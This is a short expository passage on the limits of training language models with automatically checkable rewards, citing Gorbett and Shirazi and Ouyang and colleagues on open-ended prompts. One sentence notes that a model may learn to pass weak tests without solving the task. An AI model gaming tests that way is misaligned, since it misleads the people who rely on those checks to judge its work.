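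People still have to supply the problems, solutions or tests, and a model may learn to pass weak tests without solving the task. Gorbett and Shirazi point out that this kind of reward also restricts training to areas where automatic checks exist. About 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no answer key.
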